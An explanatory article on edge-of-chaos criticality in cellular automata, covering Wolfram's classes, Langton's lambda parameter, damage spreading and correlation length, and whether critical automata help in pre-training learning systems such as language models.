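# Edge-of-chaos criticality in cellular automata and its use in pre-training learning systems

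## Cellular automata and three ways criticality could help a learner

A cellular automaton is a grid of simple cells that change state together at each time step, all following the same local rule. John von Neumann studied them in the 1940s, and John Conway's Game of Life made them famous in the 1970s. Very short rules can produce a blank grid, a repeating pattern, something close to noise, or structures that travel and collide. Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, argued that automata store, transmit and modify information best near the transition between orderly and chaotic behaviour, a region now called the edge of chaos. A system exactly at a continuous transition of this kind is critical, meaning that events in one place are statistically related to events far away, at every scale.

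Machine-learning researchers have since tried using critical and near-critical systems as fixed components of a learner, as its initial state, and as a source of its training data. Success in one of these uses does not show that the others work.

### States, neighbourhoods and rule 110

A lattice, a set of states, a neighbourhood and a rule table define a cellular automaton. The lattice is the arrangement of cells, often a line or a plane. Each cell holds one of a finite set of states. A cell's neighbourhood is the set of nearby cells, usually including the cell itself, that can affect its next state. The rule table lists the cell's next state for every possible combination of states in its neighbourhood. All cells update simultaneously using the same table.

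*Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1984) describes a one-dimensional automaton by its number of states, k, and its range, r, which gives a neighbourhood of 2r + 1 cells. With two states and a range of one, there are 2³ = 8 possible neighbourhoods. A rule table maps each neighbourhood to 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, called the elementary cellular automata.

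Wolfram also gave each of them a number. Write the eight neighbourhoods in descending order from 111 to 000, put the new state under each, and read the row of new states as a binary number. Rule 110 looks like this:

| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is 01101110, which is 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110.

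Take eight cells in a ring, so that the first and last are neighbours, and start them at 00010011. Cell 1 holds 0. Its left neighbour is cell 8, which holds 1, and its right neighbour holds 0, so its neighbourhood is 100 and its new state is 0. The other cells go the same way:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
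| Neighbourhood | 100 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 001 | 011 | 110 |
| New state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ring now reads 00110111. A second application of the same table gives 01111101.

Many of the 256 rules are equivalent to one another. Exchanging left and right turns rule 110 into rule 124, exchanging 0 and 1 turns it into rule 137, and doing both turns it into rule 193. Counting equivalent rules once leaves 88 distinct rules.

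### Four kinds of long-run behaviour

Wolfram started many automata from random rows of cells, watched what happened, and proposed that nearly all of them fall into four classes.

Class I automata settle into a uniform state. Rule 8 is an easy example because it outputs 1 only for the neighbourhood 011. After the first step, a cell can be 1 only if it was the left end of a run of two or more ones. No two such cells are adjacent, and an isolated 1 disappears at the next step, so every row is blank from the second step on.

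Class II automata settle into separate regions that stay still or repeat. Under rule 4, for example, a 1 survives only if both its neighbours are 0, so isolated 1s in the starting row stay in place forever and all other 1s disappear in the first step.

Class III is chaotic. Under rule 90, for example, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. Changing one cell in the starting row changes the two cells beside it one step later, and the outer edges of the disturbance then move one cell further out at every step. Wolfram (1986), in *Tables of Cellular Automaton Properties*, used this sensitivity to tell the classes apart. Small changes die out in class I, stay local in class II and spread without limit in class III.

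Class IV is the complex class, and rule 110 is its standard example. Localised structures form and move through a patterned background, and they spread the effect of a changed cell irregularly. Rule 110 is also known to be capable of any computation, given a suitable starting row.

These classes are judged by long-run behaviour on long rows. A ring of eight cells has only 256 possible configurations, so every rule must begin to repeat within 256 steps and is, strictly, periodic. The sample pictures in *A Note on Elementary Cellular Automata Classification* (Martínez, 2013) come from a ring of 637 cells over 318 steps, with half the cells starting at 1. The paper puts 8 of the 88 distinct rules in class I, 65 in class II, 11 in class III and 4 in class IV (rules 41, 54, 106 and 110).

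The boundaries between Wolfram's classes are not fixed. In 1984 Wolfram placed all the elementary rules in the first three classes, and two years later he gave rule 110 as an example of the fourth. A 1990 scheme by Wentian Li and Norman Packard, which Martínez reproduces, has no complex class. It counts rules 54, 106 and 110 as chaotic and rule 41 as periodic. So calling a system "class IV" is weaker evidence than it sounds, unless a measurement accompanies the label.

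For some rules, the class can be read off the table without running a simulation. If 000, 100 and 001 all lead to 0, two adjacent zeros stay zero forever and act as a wall. A long random row contains many such walls, so the stretches between them are short. Each short stretch must eventually repeat, which leaves only classes I and II. For most rules, though, Wolfram saw "no easy way" except to run the automaton. In *Undecidability of CA Classification Schemes*, Culik and Yu proved a stronger result for cellular automata in general, that no algorithm can assign every automaton to its class, even when the choice is only between the two simplest classes. The theorem does not apply to the 256 elementary rules, because they are a finite list. The difficulty of classifying rules from their tables is one reason to want a number, computed from the table, that predicts behaviour at least on average.

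### A network in place of the table

Rule tables grow quickly with the number of states and the size of the neighbourhood. On a two-dimensional grid with two states and a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, the table has 512 entries and there are 2⁵¹² possible rules, far too many to search by hand. A neural cellular automaton (NCA) replaces the table with a small neural network that takes in the neighbourhood and produces either the cell's new state or a change to add to the old one. Every cell uses the same network weights.

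Rule 110 can take this form. Let a, b and c be the left, middle and right cells, and let each hidden unit output its input when positive and 0 otherwise. Three hidden units suffice, with inputs b + c, b + c − 1 and a + b + c − 2. The cell's new state is the first unit's output minus the outputs of the other two. For the neighbourhood 111 that gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, for 011 it gives 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, and the other six cases also agree with the rule table. Unlike the table's entries, which are either 0 or 1, the weights are continuous, so an experimenter can change one slightly and test whether the change helped.

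Most NCAs go further from the classical kind than this. Their cells usually hold a list of real numbers, called channels, in place of a single discrete state. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, distinguish visible channels, such as the colour of a pixel, from hidden channels, which no one compares with a target and which the cells use for memory and for passing signals to their neighbours. The update they give is

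s(t + 1) = s(t) + f(N(t)),

where s is the state of a cell, N the contents of its neighbourhood and f the network. In the modern form that Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), each cell has 16 channels and the whole rule has about 10,000 weights. Many NCAs also update only a random subset of cells at each step, so they give up the synchrony of the classical automaton as well.

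There are two common ways to find the weights. With gradient descent, the experimenter runs the automaton for a number of steps, compares the visible channels with a target, and traces the error back through every step to work out how each weight should change. With an evolutionary method, the experimenter scores a population of candidate weight settings by how their automata behave, and generates the next population from the better ones. Evolution is convenient when the cells are strictly binary because it needs no gradient. *Reservoir Computing with Evolved Critical Neural Cellular Automata* (Pontes-Filho, Nichele and Lepperød, 2025) uses it on a one-dimensional NCA with a neighbourhood of three cells and five binary channels per cell. This NCA is closely related to the elementary automata, but its full rule table would have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 rows.

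*Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (Lemke, Ihm et al., 2026) reserves the term "neural cellular automaton" for models trained on runs of at least two consecutive steps. Other researchers also apply it to automata whose networks have random, untrained weights, and some of the language-model experiments depend on these. In this wider sense, the term covers any automaton whose rule is a small neural network.

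### Pre-training and inductive bias

Training a network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit some data. Pre-training is an earlier round of training that supplies the starting weights for the task of interest, which would otherwise be random. A language model, for instance, first learns to predict a large body of general text, and then its developers train it to answer questions.

A learner's data are rarely enough to determine what it should conclude. Suppose a learner watches rule 110 run on a grid where the neighbourhood 000 never occurs. Rules 110 and 111 differ only in their output for 000, so both fit everything the learner has seen. Whatever makes the learner prefer one rule over the other is its inductive bias.

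Such a preference can come from the architecture. The cells of an NCA receive information only from their neighbours. *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels* (2026) describes this as a structural inductive bias that stops the network from memorising positions on the grid and pushes it towards rules that work anywhere. A preference can also come from the starting weights, since training tends to find solutions that are easy to reach from them. Pre-training on one kind of data may help with another in this way, but a bias that suits one task can hinder the next.

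### Three separate claims

The feature claim is that a critical system makes a good fixed generator of features. In this approach, called reservoir computing, an experimenter writes the input into the cells, lets the rule run for some steps, and trains only a simple readout, typically a linear classifier, on the resulting states. Yilmaz tried it in 2014 with the Game of Life and many elementary rules, and Pontes-Filho and colleagues did it with their NCA after evolving it towards criticality. Testing the claim requires comparing a critical reservoir with a non-critical one of the same size and with the same readout, because many automata that nobody has shown to be critical also make usable reservoirs.

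The starting-state claim is that a learner whose own weights will change during the task trains faster, or ends up better, if it is critical at the outset. According to Pontes-Filho and colleagues, Guichard tried this directly in 2024 by pre-training an NCA to increase its correlation length, the distance over which the states of two cells remain related, and then training it to control a cart with a pole balanced on top. Pontes-Filho and colleagues point out that freezing the automaton after the first stage and attaching a linear readout would produce a system that resembles a reservoir computer.

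Freezing the weights therefore changes which claim an experiment tests. A reservoir's dynamics stay fixed, so any benefit of criticality is present throughout. If the weights are trained, they may move away from the critical point, and the benefit might vanish after a few updates. Conversely, a network with poor fixed features may be an excellent starting point if error signals pass through it well enough for training to improve those features.

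In the data claim, the automaton is separate from the learner, usually a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models), which first practises predicting what automata do next and then moves on to its real task. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained language models on 164 million tokens of neural cellular automaton output before any text, a stage known as pre-pre-training, and reported language modelling up to 6% better. The transformer doesn't need to be critical at any point, so the result, even taken at face value, is not evidence for or against the other two claims. It is also only indirect evidence about the edge of chaos, because the researchers selected automaton runs by how far the compression program gzip could shrink them, which is a rough measure of complexity and not a test for a phase transition. The best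 level of complexity also depended on the text that followed. Simpler automata worked better for models later trained on code, and more complex ones for models later trained on mathematics or web text.

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that the gain from NCA data depended on how the learner's weights were set at the start. They first reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They then changed the scale of the random starting values in the model's table of token vectors. The models with and without NCA data both improved, but the one without improved more, and the gap closed. With other starting weights, some advantage survived on small amounts of text if the automaton data came as extra computation, but it was gone by a billion tokens. When the automaton data had to share a fixed computing budget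 with text, the combination never did better than text alone. A fair test of the data's benefit therefore has to tune the starting weights of both models.

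## Langton's λ parameter and the transition from order to chaos

Langton asked under what conditions a physical system can transmit, store and modify information. He treated cellular automata as small artificial universes in which the rule serves as physical law. Because his question concerned whole families of rules, he wanted a number that could be computed from the rule table.

Langton used "computation" in an unusual sense. When people process an image with a cellular automaton, the rule is the program and the starting grid is the data. Langton had in mind cases where the starting grid also contains the computer, as in the Game of Life, where moving and blinking patterns can make up a general-purpose machine. A rule that allows this must let some patterns persist indefinitely, to serve as memory, and let others travel any distance, to carry signals. Memory and signals must also be able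 to change one another when they meet. The promising rules should therefore lie between those that freeze every pattern, which blocks signals, and those that keep everything changing, which destroys memory. Finding them requires a way to order the rules.

### Counting the entries that lead away from quiescence

Let K be the number of states and N the number of cells in a neighbourhood, including the cell itself. The rule table then has K^N entries. Choose one state, call it quiescent, and let n_q be the number of entries whose output is that state. Langton's parameter is

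λ = (K^N − n_q) / K^N,

the fraction of entries that lead to any other state. The choice of quiescent state is arbitrary, though it is usually 0.

With K = 4 states and a neighborhood of N = 5 cells, each cell responds to itself and the two cells on either side, so the rule table has 4⁵ = 1,024 entries. If all of them output 0, then λ = 0 and the whole row is blank after one step. If 563 output 0, the other 461 output nonzero states and λ is about 0.45. If 256 output 0, then λ = 768/1,024 = 0.75, and an even split of the remaining 768 entries gives each of the other three states 256 as well.

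In a rule table with K states, the quiescent state fills a share 1 − λ of the entries, and each of the other states fills λ/(K − 1) on average. The table is most mixed when these shares are equal, at λ = 1 − 1/K. For K = 4, this happens at λ = 0.75, where each state fills a quarter of the table. Entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a randomly chosen entry is, reaches its maximum of 2 bits there. It is 1.79 bits at λ = 0.5 and 1.58 bits at λ = 1, where the quiescent state no longer appears in the table. Langton therefore worked mostly with λ between 0 and 1 − 1/K.

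Langton also required that a neighbourhood filled with a single state reproduce that state, so that a uniform region stays uniform. With four states, this forces three entries in the rule table to be non-quiescent, so λ can never be 0.

There are 4^1,024 possible tables of this size, so Langton sampled them in two ways. In the random-table method, he fixed λ and generated each table from scratch, making each entry quiescent with probability 1 − λ and otherwise picking one of the other states at random. This method suits the measurement of averages. In the table-walk-through method, he began with a table that was as quiescent as the rules allowed and replaced a few entries at a time to produce each new table. This method shows where behaviour changes along a single series of related rules.

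### What Langton measured as λ rose

For a first look, Langton walked one table with K = 4 and N = 5 through the range of λ and ran it on a ring of 128 cells, starting from random states. The time the ring took to settle, its transient length, changed enormously:

| λ | Approximate transient (steps) | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | Blank |
| 0.20 | 7 to 10 | Periodic structures can persist |
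| 0.40 | 60 | Isolated periodic structures, one with a period of about 40 steps |
| 0.45 | Almost 1,000 | Periodic, with a travelling structure |
| 0.50 | 12,000 | Periodic |
| 0.65 | 10 | Chaotic |
| 0.75 | 1 | Effectively random |

The last two rows use a different measure of transient length. Below the transition, Langton timed how long the ring took to become periodic. Above it, he timed how long the density of occupied cells took to come within 1% of its long-term average, which he took as the sign of typical chaotic behaviour. The transient lengths on the two sides are therefore different quantities, but both increase near the transition. Physicists call the same lengthening near phase transitions critical slowing down.

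At λ = 0.45, Langton found a structure that reappeared every 116 steps, three cells further to the left. On a ring of 128 cells, it took 128 of these moves, or 14,848 steps, to return to its starting position. On a larger ring, the same rule produced several kinds of travelling structure, and when one of them hit a stationary structure, the collision sent another travelling structure back in the opposite direction. These are the interactions between signals and memory that he was looking for.

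Langton also started the ring blank except for a patch of 20 random cells. The active area shrank when λ was below 0.45 and spread when it was above. At λ = 0.65 it spread by about one cell per step on each side, and at 0.75 by two, the maximum for a five-cell neighbourhood.

At low λ, transient length did not depend on ring size. At λ = 0.50 it grew exponentially with the number of cells, and by 0.75 it was again independent of ring size. When transient length does not depend on size, each part of the ring settles more or less on its own. Exponential growth suggests that distant parts affect one another.

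Langton's larger survey used two-dimensional automata with eight states and a cross-shaped neighbourhood of five cells, usually on a 64 × 64 grid. From about 10,000 runs, each with a fresh table, he calculated the entropy of a single cell,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is how often state i occurs. H is 0 if the grid is blank and 3 bits if all eight states are equally common. For λ below about 0.6, most rules had an entropy either near 0 or above 0.84 bits, with few in between. The upper edge of that gap matches a common kind of chaotic rule that uses only two of the eight states, and such rules can turn up at very low λ. When he walked individual tables upwards, entropy stayed near 0, jumped at some value of λ, and then climbed fairly smoothly. Different tables jumped at different values.

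He then calculated the mutual information between pairs of cells, which measures how much the state of one reveals about the other:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B).

Suppose two cells are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time. If they always agree, the pair has two equally likely joint states, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If they are independent, the pair has four equally likely joint states, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. Langton measured mutual information between cells at different distances and between the states of one cell at successive time steps. Averaged over rules, it was close to 0 below the transition, jumped at the transition, and declined slowly as λ rose further. Correlations faded most slowly with distance and time at intermediate values of λ.

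When mutual information is plotted against entropy instead of λ, it peaks sharply at about 32% of the maximum entropy. Langton argued that storing information requires low entropy, because a stored state must not change, while transmitting it requires cells to change. A system that does both therefore needs an intermediate entropy.

### Solids, fluids and computation

Langton concluded from this that the order–chaos boundary in rule space is a phase transition, and that the capacity for computation appears near it. He compared the ordered regime to a solid and the chaotic regime to a fluid, and proposed that solid and fluid are two basic kinds of dynamics, with the states of matter as familiar examples. Wolfram's classes I and II fall in the ordered regime, class III in the chaotic regime, and class IV between them. The Game of Life fits this scheme because 140 of its 512 table entries output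 a live cell, giving λ = 0.273, which lies in the transition region for automata of its type.

Langton also compared the long transients with the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no general procedure can decide. Near the transition, an observer may be unable to tell whether an automaton will eventually freeze. Langton thought it "quite likely" that this question is undecidable too. He called the whole interpretation a conjecture.

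Langton's argument that the transition is critical, and not just a boundary between order and chaos, is less secure than his measurements because it rests on a minority of the rules he sampled. He focused on second-order transitions, the continuous kind at which a system is critical. In most of his rule tables, however, entropy jumped, which usually indicates a first-order transition, like the melting of ice. He acknowledged that both kinds seemed possible, and his evidence for the continuous kind was that a few rules fell inside the entropy gap.

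The other weak step is the inference from statistics to computation. Langton measured conditions that a computer would need, but not how well any rule computed. In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber considered the link between the two perhaps the most problematic assumption in the work, since nothing guarantees that high mutual information or long transients accompany useful computation, or only useful computation. Norman Packard had already tried to test the connection by evolving rules to perform a task.

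### Four rules with the same λ

The elementary rules are small enough to check by hand. With K = 2 and 0 as the quiescent state, λ is the fraction of 1s in the table. Here are four of them:

| Rule | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 | λ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | II |
| 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | IV |
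| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | III |
| 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | III |

Rule 232 sets each cell to the majority state among itself and its two neighbors. Under this rule a random row soon settles into stationary blocks, while rows under the other three rules keep changing. Rule 204 also has λ = 1/2, but every cell keeps its state, so the row never changes.

Rules with the same behaviour can have different values of λ. Rule 110 has five 1s in its table, so λ = 5/8. Exchanging 0 and 1 in both its inputs and outputs gives the equivalent rule 137, which has λ = 3/8.

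Li and Packard (1990), in *The Structure of the Elementary Cellular Automata Rule Space*, classified all 88 distinct rules by their behaviour from random starting rows, which allows a fuller test. Exchanging 0 and 1 turns λ into 1 − λ, so each rule can stand at the lower of its two values. Counting the 1s in the tables then gives:

| λ | Distinct rules | Uniform | Stationary or periodic | Chaotic |
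|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1/8 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 18 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 3/8 | 34 | 1 | 27 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 29 | 0 | 20 | 9 |

The chaotic column includes three rules whose chaos stays between walls, and rules 54 and 110, which Li and Packard identified as the only elementary rules with typical class IV behaviour.

The share of chaotic rules rises with λ, as Langton described, from zero to 11%, 18% and then 31% at λ = 1/2. Chaos should dominate at λ = 1/2, the most mixed value for two states, but 20 of the 29 rules there settle into stationary or periodic patterns. Individual rules can also break the trend. Rule 168, at λ = 3/8, dies out to a blank row, while rule 18, at λ = 1/4, is chaotic.

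Langton himself wrote that λ is only "roughly correlated" with behaviour when K = 2 and N = 3, which is why he used tables of at least 1,024 entries. The elementary rules do not refute his findings about larger tables, but they show that these findings describe the mixture of behaviours among rules that share a value of λ.

### Why the same fraction gives different behaviour

λ treats all table entries alike, and a running automaton does not use them equally. Rule 136 sends a random row to all 0s. Change only its output for 000, from 0 to 1, and it becomes rule 137, the twin of rule 110. That single entry governs what every blank stretch of the row does next.

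Wootters and Langton (1990), in *Is There a Sharp Phase Transition for Deterministic Cellular Automata*, divided the rule table into sections by the number of 0s in the neighbourhood and calculated the fraction of entries in each section that output 0. Two tables with the same λ can have quite different fractions in a given section, because a section can be much smaller than the whole table. For eight states and a five-cell neighbourhood, a random table built with λ = 1/2 typically deviates from that value by about 0.006. In the section for neighbourhoods with exactly four 0s, the typical deviation is 0.156. When most of the grid is quiescent, this section determines whether an isolated active cell can affect its neighbours.

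The same reasoning explains why small tables are worse. An elementary table has only three neighbourhoods with exactly two 0s, so the fraction in that section can take four values, and filling the table by coin flips at λ = 1/2 gives it a standard deviation of 0.29. More states or larger neighbourhoods put more entries in each section, so the fractions vary less by chance. Wootters and Langton found that the section fractions accounted well for both the average and the spread of entropy among the chaotic rules in their sample.

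Rules with the same λ can behave differently even when their tables are large. In *Structure of Rule Table and Phase Diagram of One Dimensional Cellular Automata*, Sakai and Kanno (2002) used Langton's own K = 4, N = 5 automata and gave 455 of the 1,024 entries a non-quiescent output, which makes λ about 0.44. They obtained periodic, chaotic and edge-of-chaos rules in similar proportions, counting a rule as edge-of-chaos if its transient lasted more than 3,000 steps. The entry for five 0s output 0 in all the periodic and edge-of-chaos tables they compared, but in only about a fifth of the chaotic ones. When they changed that entry in about ten tables, along with one other entry in each to keep λ fixed, every table switched between chaotic and periodic.

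Langton's experiments did not allow that switch because he had fixed the output for five 0s. But Sakai and Kanno found a weaker form of the same effect in entries that break shorter runs of 0s. The six entries that break a run of four each had roughly a ninth of the influence of the entry for five, and those that break a run of three had even less. The sum of these influences predicted a rule's class better than λ alone.

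### How sharp is the transition?

Langton's rule tables became chaotic at different values of λ, unlike water, which boils at a single temperature at a given pressure. Wootters and Langton asked whether this range of λ would narrow to a single point as the rule tables grew.

They began with a simple estimate. Let v be the fraction of cells in state 0, and ignore any correlation between neighbours. A cell becomes 0 if its whole neighbourhood is 0, which has probability v^N, and otherwise it becomes 0 with probability 1 − λ. When the fraction has stopped changing,

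v = v^N + (1 − v^N)(1 − λ).

A blank grid, v = 1, always satisfies this. A second, active solution appears once λ exceeds 1/N, which is 0.2 for a five-cell neighbourhood. This threshold approaches 0 as the neighbourhood grows, so the transition probably disappears in the limit of infinite N.

Increasing the number of states is more informative. With N fixed, the calculation implies that the spread in entropy shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√K. Going from 8 states to 70 would only cut the spread to a third, and the table would have 1.7 billion entries. Infinitely many states are easier to simulate. A non-zero state picked at random then practically never occurs twice, so the automaton never reuses a table entry except the one for an all-0 neighbourhood. Every other lookup is a new toss of the biased coin, and it matters only whether a cell is 0. Wootters and Langton could therefore simulate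 the limit with two states, 0 and active. A cell whose neighbourhood is all 0 becomes 0, and any other cell becomes active with probability λ.

On a 128 × 128 grid this automaton had a sharp transition at about λ = 0.27. The simple estimate of 0.2 was too low, as expected, since it ignores correlations. The transition looked second-order, because entropy rose from 0 without a jump and transients lengthened as λ approached the transition from below. This is better evidence for a continuous transition than anything in Langton's survey, but it comes from an automaton whose rule is random at every step. Deterministic rules approach this automaton only in the limit of large K, and entropy still jumped for individual eight-state tables. The result also depends on the all-0 neighbourhood always mapping to 0, and Wootters and Langton were unsure whether it would hold outside two dimensions.

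With few states, the transition is gradual. For one-dimensional rules with two states and a seven-cell neighbourhood, Packard measured how fast a small change spreads through the row. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, reproduced his curve, which rises gradually around λ = 0.25 and falls gradually around 0.80. Because 0 and 1 are interchangeable, the curve should be symmetric about 1/2, which would put the second value at 0.75. The mismatch gives some idea of how imprecise critical values estimated from such data are. They also noted that Langton's averages for finite K had no sharp transition, and that individual rules differed widely from the average at most values of λ.

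Another response was to refine the description of rule space. Li, Packard and Langton (1990), in *Transition Phenomena in Cellular Automata Rule Space*, used information-theoretic measures to distinguish six kinds of behaviour, with complex and locally chaotic rules as separate groups. Li and Packard had already concluded from their study of the elementary rules that there is no unique "route to chaos", because a rule table can change in many different orders. Other researchers added a second parameter to λ. *Quiescent String Dominance Parameter F* introduces one that depends on how the rule treats runs of quiescent cells. *Quiescent String Dominance Parameter F and Classification of One-Dimensional Cellular Automata* reports that the classes for K = 4 and N = 5 overlap even when both parameters are used, so a rule's position on this two-dimensional map determines only the probability that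 it is chaotic.

Olbrich (2008) objected in the lecture slides *Complex Systems Methods* that Langton used "phase transition" only as a metaphor. Rule tables change in discrete steps, so λ is not a continuous control like temperature, and a qualitative change in behaviour is not by itself a phase transition. Olbrich also noted that Langton had no quantitative test for criticality.

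## What "critical" means and how it is measured

Whether Olbrich is right that Langton had no quantitative test for criticality depends on what "critical" means. Researchers use the word for three conditions, and a system can meet one without meeting the others.

### Edge, transition and self-organisation

At the edge of chaos, a change to one cell neither dies out, as in an ordered system, nor spreads, as in a chaotic one. Wolfram had already used the effects of such changes to tell his classes of cellular automata apart.

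In physics, a system is critical when it is at a continuous phase transition. Such a transition occurs at a particular value of a control parameter, such as temperature, with a different phase on each side. The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, and heat disrupts the alignment. On an infinite grid, magnetisation falls smoothly as the temperature rises, reaches 0 at the critical temperature and stays there. At that temperature, clusters of aligned spins come in every size.

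In self-organised criticality, a system reaches the critical point without anyone setting the parameter. *What Isn't Complexity?* (2015) contrasts the tuned balance of the edge of chaos with a sandpile, where grains land until the pile loses as much sand as it gains, and it then stays in that condition by itself. In *Self-organized criticality in neural network models*, Rybarsch and Bornholdt (2013) describe a network of 1,024 on–off nodes that runs until its states repeat in a cycle. One randomly chosen node then loses an incoming connection if its state changed during the cycle, and gains one if it did not. Frozen networks therefore gain connections and active ones lose them. From different starting points, the average settled at about 2.55 connections per node. Larger networks came closer to 2, where the transition between frozen and active networks occurs at infinite size.

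*Self-Organized Criticality in Asynchronously Tuned Elementary Cellular Automata* (Gunji, 2013) reported a similar result for elementary automata whose cells update in random order and adjust their own rule tables as they run. The density of 1s fell over time roughly as t^−0.16, the rate at the critical point of directed percolation, a standard model of water seeping down through randomly open channels. Other asynchronous elementary automata show this decay only when an experimenter sets the update probability to a critical value. Gunji's evidence is that the density curves of various rules, on rings of 1,000 cells, lie near a line of the expected slope, which is suggestive but not a strict test.

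Using an external search to find weights that make an automaton critical is a form of tuning. Pontes-Filho and colleagues suggest that their evolved automaton may still be self-organised because it copes with extreme starting rows. That argument concerns only the starting states, and the rule still came from the search.

### Following a flipped cell

Damage spreading puts a number on the first condition. Run two copies of an automaton that differ in one cell, and mark with a 1 every place where they disagree. If x is the original row, u the row of marks and F the rule applied to a whole row, then

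u(t + 1) = F(x(t)) ⊕ F(x(t) ⊕ u(t)),

where ⊕ compares two rows cell by cell and gives 1 where they differ.

Rule 0 outputs 0 for every neighbourhood, so both copies are blank after one step and the damage is gone. Under rule 204, which never changes a row, the damage stays at one cell forever. Under rule 90 each cell becomes the ⊕ of its two neighbours. The original row then cancels out of the formula, and the damage itself evolves by rule 90:

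| Step | Damage around the flipped cell | Damaged cells | Copies in the Lyapunov count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 2 | 16 |

The outer edges of the damage move one cell per step, the fastest a three-cell neighbourhood allows. The number of damaged cells rises and falls because two pieces of damage that reach the same cell cancel. Wolfram Science's *Pascal's triangle and rule 90* gives the number at step t as 2 raised to the number of 1s in t written in binary. At step 1,000 (1111101000 in binary), there are 2⁶ = 64 damaged cells, spread over a span of 2,001 cells.

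The last column relies on the Lyapunov exponent, which in a system with continuous variables is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. A positive value is the usual sign of chaos. The definition does not carry over directly to automata, because the smallest possible difference is one whole cell and the region where two configurations differ can widen only by a fixed amount per step. The distance therefore never grows exponentially.

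Bagnoli, Rechtman and Ruffo (1992), in *Damage spreading and Lyapunov exponents in cellular automata*, prevented these cancellations. Whenever one damaged cell would damage several, they make a separate copy of the system for each, with only that cell damaged, and count the copies. The exponent, written Λ here to distinguish it from Langton's λ, is the long-run average of the natural logarithm of the factor by which the number of copies grows each step. Rule 0 leaves no copies, so Λ = −∞. Rule 204 leaves one, so Λ = ln 1 = 0. Rule 90 doubles the number at each step, so Λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The maximum for elementary rules is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which rule 150 reaches because flipping any cell in a neighbourhood always changes the output.

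For most rules the growth depends on the row. Under the majority rule, 232, flipping a cell changes a neighbour's next state only when the other two cells that determine that state differ. The exponent is therefore an average over a run. Bagnoli and colleagues measured it for all 88 distinct rules on rings of 256 and 512 cells.

Λ = 0 does not reliably mark the edge of chaos. Rule 204 meets the definition because its disturbances neither die nor spread, but its cells never change state. The transition also does not always occur at Λ = 0. Bagnoli and colleagues modelled the spread of damage by replacing each rule's actual responses with random ones, a fraction p of which passed damage on. Damage died out below p ≈ 0.441, but at that threshold the number of copies was already growing, with Λ ≈ 0.24.

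A positive exponent can also be misleading, because several rules that settle into periodic patterns had one. When the researchers added a little noise by swapping a few randomly chosen pairs of cells at each step, the exponents of many periodic rules fell to 0 or −∞.

Rule 90 also shows that a chaotic rule can be easy to predict. After 2ᵏ steps, each cell is the ⊕ of the two cells that started 2ᵏ places to its left and right. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six such jumps give the row at step 1,000 without computing the steps between. According to MathWorld, the rule is additive, so the future of any row is a combination of the patterns that single cells produce. *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata* gives the time needed to predict rules of this kind t steps ahead as on the order of t, or log t with many processors in parallel, whereas simulating one cell's future step by step takes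 about t² cell updates. For cellular automata in general, no comparable parallel shortcut exists unless every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time also has a fast parallel solution, which most computer scientists doubt. Spreading damage is therefore evidence that small errors in the starting row matter, but not that the future is hard to compute.

### Correlation length

The second condition, criticality at a continuous transition, concerns how far apart two cells can be and still have related states. In the Ising model, the correlation between spins at distance r is

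C(r) = ⟨s(0)s(r)⟩ − ⟨s⟩²,

where s is a spin and the angle brackets denote an average. The second term removes the agreement that comes merely from most spins pointing the same way. Above the critical temperature, and at large distances,

C(r) ∝ exp(−r/ξ),

and ξ is the correlation length. To estimate it, plot the logarithm of C(r) against r and fit a straight line, whose slope is −1/ξ. If C is 0.50 at distance 2 and 0.25 at distance 4, then ξ = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 cells.

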